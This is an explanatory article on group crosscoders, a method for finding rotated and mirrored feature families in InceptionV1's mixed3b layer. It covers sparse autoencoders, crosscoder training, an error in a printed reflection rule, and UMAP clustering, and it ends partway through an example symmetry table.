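# Group crosscoders and symmetric feature families in InceptionV1

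## What to know first: rotated features, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A group crosscoder is a tool for studying symmetry inside a neural network. It takes the network's internal activity on one image and uses a set of learned patterns to predict the activity on rotated and mirrored copies of that image. Liv Gorton introduced the method in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) and applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. That network contains many detectors that respond to the same shape in different orientations, although nobody designed it to have them. Researchers had sorted these detectors into families by eye in 2020. Gorton's method produced groups that largely match those families, and it also provided a way to identify which rotations and reflections leave a detector's pattern unchanged.

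### Groups, invariance and equivariance

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each layer therefore produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each position. Each entry in a vector is the output of one filter, which interpretability researchers call a neuron even though it operates at every position. Gorton studied mixed3b, a layer with 480 neurons. It is the last of the five "early vision" layers, which together have 1,056 neurons that respond to edges, textures, curves and simple shapes.

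In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives a member of the set, and every member can be undone by a member of the set. For example, rotations of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Gorton used a larger group, with 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 mirror reflections. This is the dihedral group of order 32, which Gorton writes as D32, after its number of elements. (Some authors count only the rotations and would write D16.) An image's orbit is the set of all pictures the group makes from it, which under D32 means 32 versions of the same scene.

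A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input changes nothing: f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g. It is equivariant if transforming the input changes the output in a matching way:

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

The transformation g acts on the image on the left and on the activations on the right, and the two actions can look quite different. Translation is the standard example. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the activity in a convolutional layer moves right too, because the layer applies the same filters at every position.

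Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, applied the definition to ten neurons in mixed3b that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Let f(x) be the list of their outputs at one position in the image, and suppose for simplicity that their preferred orientations are exactly 36 degrees apart. A curve near the third neuron's preferred orientation might give (0, 0, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the image by 36 degrees around that position moves each value to the next neuron, giving (0, 0, 0, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). So g rotates the image on one side of the equation and cycles the list on the other. In the real network, the spacing is uneven and the equation holds only approximately.

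Equivariant neurons can feed into invariant ones. For example, InceptionV1 combines curve detectors of all orientations into circle detectors, which respond the same way however the image is rotated.

### The families that researchers found by hand

The curve detectors became well known through the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* whose aim was to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. Its glossary defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing.

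The researchers had stronger evidence for the curve family than a resemblance between pictures. When they rotated photographs that strongly excited one curve detector, that neuron gradually stopped firing while its neighbour started, and together the neurons covered all orientations. The detectors also responded as expected to artificial curves. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original.

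Rotated families are common in early vision, but some repeat before a full turn. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees. Detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues also found families across other transformations. Circle detectors occur at many sizes, usually with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Some neurons respond to one hue surrounded by its opposite, with variants for hues around the colour wheel. Colour contrast neurons, which respond to one hue on each side, vary in both hue and orientation. These two variations are entangled because shifting the hue by 180 degrees swaps the colours, as half a turn does. In the middle layers, rotated families become rarer and mirrored pairs become more common, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left or right.

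The weights between layers showed the same symmetry. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. They all take input from the same two combinations of neurons in the previous layer, and the pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. This is good evidence that the rotated copies are part of the network's computation and not an artifact of the photographs used to test it.

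Olah and colleagues said, however, that the work was slow because they had to pore over individual neurons to find the families. Some families were missing rotated copies. In other cases the copies were inexact, with one neuron wired a little differently or responding to an extra case, so anyone who studied one member and generalised to the rest could miss something. A few sets of variants, such as human and dog versions of one detector, are not related by a simple transformation of the image.

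### Superposition

A copy of a feature that is missing from a list of neurons may still be present in the network. Researchers who study a network neuron by neuron hope that each feature has its own neuron, but by 2020 the Circuits researchers already had counterexamples. One neuron deep in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. This was a serious obstacle for the Circuits project, which aimed to work out the network's algorithms from its weights.

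The researchers saw this mixing happen in one case. The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

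*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these directions, but the features then interfere, because one active feature makes the others look slightly active. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out the small false signals. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

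The term "superposition" is now used a little more strictly than in early accounts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature with tolerable error. A neuron that responds to several features does not by itself prove superposition, because features at right angles to one another also look mixed if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

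### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a method for recovering such directions from a network's activations. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is the nonnegative strength of that feature on input x. An encoder computes the strengths with a linear map and a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so that a few features account for each input. An SAE normally has many more features than the layer has neurons, which is necessary if the layer is in superposition.

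SAEs first succeeded on language models. In June 2024, Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied them to the network where the problem of polysemantic neurons first came up. Layers such as mixed3b consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained the SAE for mixed3b on the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are concentrated. This SAE had eight features for every neuron. Its training activations came from ten positions in each image of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that InceptionV1 was trained on, and the sampling favoured positions with strong activity. The SAE processed five billion activations during training.

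Gorton then measured how the features respond to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons. So at least some of the gaps in the curve family came from looking at neurons one at a time.

The Circuits researchers had listed the neuron mixed3b/n/359 as a "double curve" detector because it fires for curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This would be expected if the double-curve feature were an artefact, but the evidence is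 a trend across three SAEs for one neuron. Gorton called the paper a very early report that offered examples and not a systematic test.

In a later appendix correcting the study, Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. An SAE trained on a single branch will therefore miss some features.

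Later research has also given reasons to be cautious about an SAE's features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, where the true directions are known. In one version of the test, two popular types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered at most 9 per cent of the directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. The evidence for the curve features is stronger because Gorton checked them against artificial curves.

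SAEs also don't group features into symmetric families. They return a long list of features in no particular order, and nothing in the training connects a curve feature with its rotated versions, so someone has to find the families afterwards.

### Crosscoders

The tool that closed this gap, the crosscoder, was developed for a different problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described it in a research note published on 25 October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The note is about features that persist through many layers of a language model. Training a separate SAE on each layer produces a new entry for the same feature at every layer. In the note's invented example, a network with three features yields 13 entries this way. A crosscoder describes all the layers with one shared list, which in the ideal case has three entries.

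Write $a^l(x)$ for the activations of layer l on input x. The encoder adds up contributions from every layer and produces one set of feature strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\,a^l(x) + b_{enc}\Big)$$

Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activations from the shared strengths:

$$\hat a^l(x) = W^l_{dec}\,f(x) + b^l_{dec}$$

The loss adds the squared errors of all the layers to a sparsity penalty:

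$$L = \sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat a^l(x)\|^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|W^l_{dec,i}\|$$

The last factor is the length of feature i's decoder vector in each layer, summed over layers. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalising its length. For a feature whose decoder vector has length 1 in each of 16 layers, the sum is 16, but the length of the combined vector is only 4. For a feature with length 4 in a single layer, both are 4. The sum therefore favours features that belong to few layers, which suited a project studying what is specific to a layer or a model. Where that does not matter, Lindsey and colleagues recommend the combined length as more efficient, and Gorton's group crosscoder uses it.

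A crosscoder treats two directions in different layers as one feature if they are active on the same inputs, even when the directions have little in common. Training separate SAEs and clustering their features afterwards could give a similar result, but chance variation between training runs makes the matches unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that crosscoders build this clustering into training. On an 18-layer model, their crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, though at large budgets it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. They presented all of this as preliminary.

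The note also used crosscoders to compare two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) later showed that the L1 penalty can make a feature shared by both models look as if it belonged to only one. More recent work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of data.

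Gorton's paper on group crosscoders appeared six days after the Anthropic note and still used an L1 penalty. It kept the shared feature strengths and separate decoders, but Gorton used one decoder for each rotation or reflection of the image, while Lindsey and colleagues had used one for each layer. Separate decoders let a feature change direction, which is necessary because turning an image moves the activity for a curve from one set of neurons to another. A crosscoder can record both as the same feature.

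## Collecting the activations and training the model

Gorton chose the layer mixed3b because researchers had already found feature families there, so the method's results could be checked against them. The transformations were those of the group D32, which includes rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees. Gorton doesn't explain this step size, but it suits the layer. It is smaller than the average spacing of the ten curve neurons, and the 16 rotations include the quarter turn and the half turn after which hatch and line detectors, respectively, repeat.

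Instead of combining several layers, a group crosscoder keeps the layer l fixed and joins the activations for every transformed copy of an image I end to end:

$$x = [\,a^l(gI) : g \in G\,]$$

Here G is the group, and a^l(gI) is the activation vector at one point of the image after transformation g. For D32 and mixed3b, each x has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, or 15,360 in all.

### Following one point through 32 images

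InceptionV1 processes all 32 versions of each ImageNet picture, producing a 28 by 28 grid of activation vectors in mixed3b for each version. Gorton discards every position outside a circle around the centre of the grid. When a square picture is turned by 22.5 degrees, its corners are cut off and parts of the frame are left blank. A centred circle maps onto itself under every rotation and reflection, so each point inside it has a counterpart in all 32 copies. The circle also needs a margin inside the grid's edge, because each neuron in mixed3b responds to a patch of the picture much wider than one grid cell.

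Without this mask, some samples would come from the blank areas or the artificial edges beside them. Only eight of the 32 transformations (the rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four of the reflections) map a square exactly onto itself. The artificial edges would therefore appear in the other 24 blocks, and a researcher could mistake the resulting pattern for a real symmetry of the features.

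Gorton then draws ten positions without replacement from inside the circle of the untransformed image, with probability proportional to the L2 norm (length) of each position's activation vector. In the earlier SAE study, Gorton explained that sampling this way reduces the computation wasted on modelling the small activations that most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce. Curves are particularly easy to miss. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) found that curve neurons fire at only 10 per cent of positions. The sampling also favours positions that excite the layer when the picture is upright. They may excite it less after a rotation, so the untransformed block probably contains larger activations than the other blocks.

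The last step in preparing a sample is to find the same point in the other 31 copies. Gorton applies the inverse transformation to each grid of activations, then reads the vector at the sampled coordinates. For example, if a dog's ear lies at the upper right of the circle, a half turn moves it to the lower left, and the inverse transformation moves its activations back to the upper right. Without this step, the sampled position in the rotated copy might correspond to grass, and the crosscoder would have to predict the response to grass from the response to an ear. Over many pictures, such predictions would approach the layer's typical activity, and only points near the centre would carry much information about rotation.

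This realignment moves whole vectors around the grid without changing the 480 numbers in each one. The vector for the turned ear is still the network's response to a turned ear, which is what the crosscoder has to learn.

The match is approximate for most rotations because a rotated point usually falls between cells. For example, a turn of 22.5 degrees moves a point ten cells to the right of the centre to about 9.2 cells right and 3.8 cells up. The position then has to be rounded to the nearest cell, or several neighbours blended, and Gorton doesn't specify which. Rotating the picture itself also blends pixels, which loses a little fine detail. Quarter turns avoid both problems, which could make blocks 90 degrees apart look slightly more alike than they should, especially for features that respond to fine texture.

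### Encoder, decoder and loss

The crosscoder takes the activations on the untransformed image, written x₀, and predicts the whole of x:

$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d$$

Training minimizes the following loss over the set X of samples:

$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\|W_{d,i}\|_2\Big)$$

The first term is the squared prediction error over all 32 blocks. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. With m for the number of features, the parts have these sizes:

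| Symbol | Meaning | Size for D32 and mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | activations on the untransformed image | 480 |
| x | activations on all 32 versions | 15,360 |
| f(x₀) | feature strengths | m |
| W_e | encoder weights | m × 480 |
| b_e | encoder bias | m |
| W_d | decoder weights | 15,360 × m |
| b_d | decoder bias | 15,360 |

Column i of W_d, written W_{d,i}, is the dictionary vector of feature i. It has one block of 480 weights for each transformation.

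A feature might, for example, fire on a curve in one orientation. The model computes the feature's strength from the upright image alone and multiplies all 32 of the feature's blocks by it. To keep the error low, the first block has to match the layer's response to that curve, the second block its response to the curve turned by 22.5 degrees, and so on through the rotations and reflections. The dictionary vector therefore records how mixed3b responds to one pattern in 32 positions.

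Lindsey and colleagues had tried similar designs on language models. In one, the encoder read the activity before a processing step, and the decoder rebuilt the activity before and after it. They also tested crosscoders in which each feature reads from one layer and predicts that layer and all later ones. These needed three to four times as many features to match the loss of a crosscoder that read from and wrote to every layer. Part of that gap may come from the limits on the decoder, but it suggests that restricting the encoder reduces accuracy.

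### Why each block is an average

Two patches can produce nearly the same activations when upright and different ones after a rotation, because InceptionV1 is only approximately equivariant. The encoder cannot tell such patches apart. The single prediction that minimizes squared error across them is their mean, so the decoder learns an average response.

The calculation is simple if feature i is the only active feature and the penalty is negligible. Write a_g for the activations under transformation g and b_g for the matching part of the decoder bias. The block with the lowest error is then

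$$d_{i,g} = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x_0)\,(a_g - b_g)}{\sum_x f_i(x_0)^2}$$

Each block holds the average response per unit of feature strength, with strong activations counting for more. For example, if a feature always fires with strength 1, the bias is zero, and a neuron's activation after a quarter turn is 8 for half of the patches and 0 for the other half, the block will contain 4, although no patch produces that value. When several features are active at once, each block instead holds its feature's average contribution after subtracting the other features' contributions.

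A block can therefore show how a layer usually responds to a rotated pattern, but not how much that response varies. An encoder that read all 32 copies could pick up more of the variation. Gorton restricted the encoder because of feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels over many steps until the image strongly excites a chosen feature. With Gorton's encoder, each step takes one pass through the network, as with an SAE, but it would take 32 if the encoder needed all the transformed copies.

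### Two ways to penalise a dictionary vector

The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its dictionary vector. If the penalty used strength alone, training could lower it by halving every strength and doubling the length of every dictionary vector, which would not make the features any sparser.

With r_g for the length of the block for transformation g, Gorton's joint length and the sum that Lindsey and colleagues used are:

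$$\text{Gorton: } \sqrt{\sum_g r_g^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Lindsey and colleagues: } \sum_g r_g$$

The sum favours features specific to one layer or model, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues a loss that they could compare with the total loss of separate SAEs. The joint length would make that comparison unfair because it penalises features that spread over many layers less than the sum does. However, the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

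Gorton doesn't discuss the choice of the joint length, but it suits the problem. A rotated curve is still a curve, so most features should have a substantial block for every transformation. There is also no set of 32 separate SAEs to compare the loss with.

The two penalties affect weak blocks differently, as Minder and colleagues showed for crosscoders with two blocks. Under the sum, the pressure to shorten a block is the same whatever its length, so a short block can end up at zero. Under the joint length, the pressure on block g is proportional to r_g divided by the length of the whole vector, so it fades as the block shrinks. If mixed3b represented the mirror image of some pattern only weakly, the sum could erase that block and make the mirrored response look absent.

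The joint length has the opposite bias. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders with each penalty on pairs of activations from language models. They called a feature exclusive if one of its two blocks made up more than 90 per cent of their summed length. For a pair of layers, 28 per cent of features were exclusive under the weakest sum penalty and about 1 per cent under the strongest, while the joint length produced none at any setting. So if every feature in Gorton's crosscoder has 32 sizeable blocks, the penalty may be partly responsible, and the lengths alone don't show that InceptionV1 represents each feature in every orientation.

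### What the training costs

Gorton doesn't report the number of features. For illustration, assume 3,840, the same ratio of features to neurons as in Gorton's earlier SAE for one branch of mixed3b. The approximate weight counts, leaving out biases, would be:

| | SAE | Group crosscoder | Group crosscoder whose encoder reads all 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 59 million |
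| Decoder | 1.8 million | 59 million | 59 million |
| Total | 3.7 million | 60.8 million | 118 million |

Restricting the encoder to one copy therefore removes almost half of the weights, but the model is still more than 16 times as large as the SAE. Much of it is redundant, because features for the same curve in ten orientations would have nearly the same 32 blocks in a different order, and the crosscoder has to learn each feature separately. This redundancy is useful as evidence because the loss doesn't force the ten vectors to agree.

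Collecting the data also takes a lot of computation and storage. If Gorton used ImageNet's standard training set of about 1.28 million pictures, InceptionV1 had to process 41 million images. Ten samples from each picture give 12.8 million samples, which would take up nearly 800 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The same number of samples for an ordinary SAE would take up about 25 gigabytes.

### The missing settings

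Gorton reports ten samples per image, a single epoch (one pass through the data) and λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷. The earlier SAEs trained for far longer, taking about 500 epochs to reach 5 billion activations. On the assumption above, the group crosscoder received 12.8 million samples, or about 410 million activation vectors if each block counts separately. It is hard to judge whether that was enough, because Gorton gives neither a reconstruction error nor a training curve. Separate errors for the 32 blocks would be most useful, because they would show how much worse the crosscoder predicts rotated activations than the upright ones it receives.

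The number of features active on a typical sample is also missing, and λ is a poor substitute for it. The earlier SAE for mixed3b used a λ of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost 12 times the crosscoder's, but the two losses have different scales. With 32 equal blocks, the squared error grows by a factor of 32 and the joint length by only about 5.7. If the activations had the same scale in both studies, the crosscoder's penalty was therefore about 66 times weaker relative to its error. A weaker penalty usually leaves more features active, and features that are active alongside many others are harder to interpret individually.

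Gorton also omits the radius of the mask and doesn't mention repeat runs. Repeats matter because training runs vary by chance. In Delisle and Tan's standard crosscoders for language models, 60 to 73 per cent of features had a close match in another run. Those crosscoders used a different sparsity rule, so the figure may not carry over to InceptionV1, but a family that appeared in several runs would be more convincing than one that appeared once.

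Gorton doesn't appear to have released code for collecting the activations or training the crosscoder. The paper links only to a modified version of Lucent, a feature visualisation library. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also check their copy of InceptionV1, because Gorton found in the earlier study that Lucent's version differed from the original in one normalisation step, and that this changed the network's behaviour significantly.

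### The method Gorton tried first

Before Lindsey and colleagues published their note, Gorton had been looking for symmetric features with ordinary SAEs. The paper's appendix describes this approach but includes no results. It uses the same realigned activations and an SAE already trained on mixed3b, so no new model is necessary. For each SAE feature, Gorton recorded its strength on every transformed copy of every sample:

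$$q_{j,k} = \text{strength of the feature on transformation } k \text{ of sample } j$$

If two features detect the same curve a quarter turn apart, the record of one should match the record of the other after a shift of four steps. The shift must stay within each sample's 32 entries and leave the order of the samples unchanged. A search for families compares every pair of features under all 32 transformations. This method keeps the response to each sample, whereas the crosscoder's blocks average over samples.

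Gorton preferred the crosscoder because it moves the heavy computation into training. A record q gains 32 entries with every sample, so 12.8 million samples would give each feature 410 million numbers. The search would have to compare about 7.4 million pairs of the 3,840 features, 32 times each. Using fewer samples would make the search manageable, but rare features might hardly appear in them. A dictionary vector has 15,360 entries regardless of the number of training samples, so comparing all the features takes little computation once the crosscoder is trained.

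## Finding families and reading symmetries from the trained model

Training produces one dictionary vector for each feature, with a block for every rotation and reflection, but doesn't group the features into families. Gorton finds families by comparing whole vectors, and finds a feature's symmetries by comparing the blocks within its vector.

### Comparing two features in every orientation

Both comparisons use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Applied directly to two dictionary vectors, it would miss most families, because features for the same curve in different orientations have the same blocks in a different order. Gorton therefore reorders the blocks of one vector in every way that corresponds to a member of the group, and keeps the highest score:

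$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos(d_i,\, g(d_j))$$

Here d_i is the dictionary vector of feature i, and g(d_j) is the dictionary vector of feature j with its blocks reordered as if g had first transformed the pattern. The reordering moves whole blocks without changing the 480 numbers inside each one. The method doesn't require working out which neuron replaces which when an image is rotated, because the crosscoder has learned this from the data.

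A smaller group with four rotations and four reflections shows how the measure works. Let e stand for no change, r for a quarter turn counterclockwise and s for a horizontal flip, so that sr² means two quarter turns followed by a flip. The blocks come in this order:

$$[e,\; r,\; r^2,\; r^3,\; s,\; sr,\; sr^2,\; sr^3]$$

Suppose the layer responds to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with four vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another: v₀, v₉₀, v₁₈₀ and v₂₇₀. Suppose also that the flip leaves the curves at 0 and 180 degrees unchanged and swaps the other two. Features for two of these curves then have the following blocks:

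| Feature | Rotation blocks | Reflection blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0 degrees | v₀, v₉₀, v₁₈₀, v₂₇₀ | v₀, v₂₇₀, v₁₈₀, v₉₀ |
| Curve at 90 degrees | v₉₀, v₁₈₀, v₂₇₀, v₀ | v₂₇₀, v₁₈₀, v₉₀, v₀ |

In this simplified setting, the cosine is the share of positions that match. The two rows disagree in all eight positions, so their plain cosine is 0. Moving the first block of each half to the end of that half turns the upper row into the lower one. The cosine then becomes 1, so the two features count as rotated copies under this measure.

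In the real layer, few pairs will score exactly 1. Rotations come in steps of 22.5 degrees, so two otherwise identical curve features can still be up to 11.25 degrees apart after the best rotation. InceptionV1's rotated copies of a feature are also inexact.

### An error in the printed reflection rule

The shift in the example is the paper's rule for rotations, and it is correct. For a reflection, Gorton's text swaps the two halves and then reverses the new second half, except for its first block:

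$$[s,\; sr,\; sr^2,\; sr^3,\; e,\; r^3,\; r^2,\; r]$$

This can't be right, because flipping a picture twice restores it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built rotations and reflections into a network's architecture, and their diagrams for a similar group of eight show the same property. A reflection makes the blocks change places in pairs, so a second reflection puts them back. Applying Gorton's printed rule twice instead gives

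$$[e,\; r^3,\; r^2,\; r,\; s,\; sr^3,\; sr^2,\; sr]$$

and the original order returns only after four applications. Reversing both halves after the swap solves the problem:

$$[s,\; sr^3,\; sr^2,\; sr,\; e,\; r^3,\; r^2,\; r]$$

The corrected order follows from what the blocks mean. If a flip comes first, the block for a quarter turn must hold the response to a flip followed by a quarter turn. A counterclockwise turn looks clockwise in a mirror, so this equals three counterclockwise quarter turns followed by a flip (sr³). The same reasoning puts r³ in the position for sr.

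Gorton's stated goals for the operation also require both reversals. One goal is for the rotation half to run counterclockwise and the reflection half clockwise, but the swap alone leaves each half running in the opposite direction.

The error affects shapes that no rotation can turn into their mirror images. For example, a hook could have responses h₀, h₉₀, h₁₈₀ and h₂₇₀, and its mirror image could have responses m₀, m₉₀, m₁₈₀ and m₂₇₀, with all eight vectors at right angles to one another.

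| Vector | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | h₀, h₉₀, h₁₈₀, h₂₇₀ | m₀, m₂₇₀, m₁₈₀, m₉₀ |
| Mirror-image hook | m₀, m₉₀, m₁₈₀, m₂₇₀ | h₀, h₂₇₀, h₁₈₀, h₉₀ |
| Hook after the printed rule | m₀, m₂₇₀, m₁₈₀, m₉₀ | h₀, h₂₇₀, h₁₈₀, h₉₀ |
| Hook after the corrected rule | m₀, m₉₀, m₁₈₀, m₂₇₀ | h₀, h₂₇₀, h₁₈₀, h₉₀ |

Under the printed rule, the hook matches its mirror image in six of eight positions and scores 0.75, when it should score 1. Adding a rotation doesn't raise the score. With 16 rotations, only 18 of 32 blocks match, for a score of about 0.56.

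The error doesn't affect curves and lines because their mirror images are also rotated copies, which the rotation rule finds by itself. But *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) also reports detectors for spirals and S-shapes in mixed3b. A method that followed the printed rule could put left-handed and right-handed spirals in separate families.

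The printed lists of blocks are also too long. The paper writes the group as D₂ₘ, where 2m is the number of elements, but runs the powers of r up to 2m. For D₃₂, this would give 66 blocks instead of 32, because the rotations should stop at r¹⁵. Both problems are in the printed text and may not be in the code that produced the results.

### Turning the scores into a map

The scores form a large square table with one row and one column for each feature. Gorton looked for clusters in this table using UMAP, which places similar items near each other in a space with few dimensions. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe UMAP as building a network of neighbours and then drawing that network.

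S measures similarity, but UMAP requires a square matrix of distances when users supply their own table (umap-learn, *UMAP API Guide*). Gorton calls the table a distance matrix but doesn't give the conversion from S. The obvious choice is 1 − S, which puts exact rotated copies at distance 0. Entering S unchanged would make the least similar features look closest.

In the first step, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each feature i and gives the link to neighbour j a weight:

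$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, D_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

D_ij is the distance between features i and j, and ρ_i is the distance from feature i to its nearest neighbour, not counting neighbours at distance 0. That neighbour and any exact copies of feature i always get the full weight of 1. UMAP chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for the software's default of 15 neighbours. Each feature therefore has its own scale, so the same distance can count as large in a crowded region and small in a sparse one. The weight of a link can also depend on which of its two features it is calculated from. UMAP combines the two weights, a and b, as a + b − ab, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75.

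In the second step, UMAP gives each feature a position in the low-dimensional space and repeatedly adjusts the positions. It pulls linked features together in proportion to the weight of their link and pushes each feature away from a random sample of the others. The forces weaken over time until the layout settles.

The resulting map is mainly a guide to which features are neighbours. McInnes and colleagues warn that its axes have no specific meaning, and Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) repeats the warning. UMAP can also produce structure that isn't in the data. When McInnes and colleagues applied it to random points that evenly filled a cube, small values of k produced spurious patterns.

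Giving every nearest neighbour full weight is also risky, because a feature that resembles nothing else still gets strong links. According to the umap-learn documentation, too many such features can artificially connect a map. The software has a setting that cuts links beyond a chosen distance, but Gorton doesn't report this setting or the value of k.

Errors in the table of distances also affect the map. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes a way to improve UMAP's choice of neighbours, notes that UMAP's second step uses only the network built in the first, so any mistake in that network carries over into the layout. If the code used the printed reflection rule, the map could show mirror-image features that belong together as separate clusters.

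Gorton ran UMAP twice. The first run used the table of distances to place the features in four dimensions. The second compared the points by cosine similarity and reduced the four dimensions to two for plotting. Gorton says that using two runs best preserves the high-dimensional structure, but the paper doesn't compare this with a single run.

Using cosine in the second run is questionable. Cosine compares the directions of points from the origin, but the forces in the first run depend only on the differences between points. Shifting the whole four-dimensional map would therefore change the cosines without changing those forces. Two clusters in the same direction from the origin but at different distances could also end up together in the final plot.

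### The families in mixed3b

The final plot showed distinct clusters, which Gorton judged to largely match the families researchers had already proposed for mixed3b. The crosscoder was trained without those family labels, so the match suggests that the method can recover much of the earlier sorting without someone inspecting every neuron.

The earlier sorting in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* included boundary detectors, which combine cues such as changes in colour and texture to find the edge of an object. Other neurons in the layer combine curves into circles, spirals and "evolutes", in which the curves face away from the middle. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, which is a useful cue in a dataset with many dogs. Some neurons fit no clear category, such as those that seem to be developing into detectors for animal body parts but still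 respond to many other things.

These families are an imperfect standard. The *Overview* calls them ad hoc. It suggests that some may be real, but describes many others as categories of convenience or expresses low confidence in them. A cluster that disagrees with the list could therefore be an error by the crosscoder or an improvement on the list.

Another experiment supports four of the families. Olah and colleagues trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond equally to all rotations. They found counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors in its version of mixed3b, although the network's accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it.

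Gorton also found structure within clusters. Divot detectors respond to sharp curves that stick out, and the cluster that Gorton labelled "divots and corners" ranges from angular shapes to curved ones. The similarity measure makes such a range easier to see because it accounts for rotation. Features that differ only in orientation should lie close together, so most of the spread within a cluster should reflect other differences. A map based on plain cosine similarity would also spread the features out by orientation, which could hide the change from corners to curves.

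### Reading the symmetries of one feature

To find the symmetries of a single feature, Gorton splits its dictionary vector into blocks and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair. For D32, this gives a 32 × 32 table. The method doesn't reorder any blocks, so the mistake in the reflection rule can't affect it.

For the curve at 0 degrees in the small example, the table is:

| | e | r | r² | r³ | s | sr | sr² | sr³ |
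|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **r** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **r²** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **r³** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **s** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sr** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **sr²** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **sr³** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

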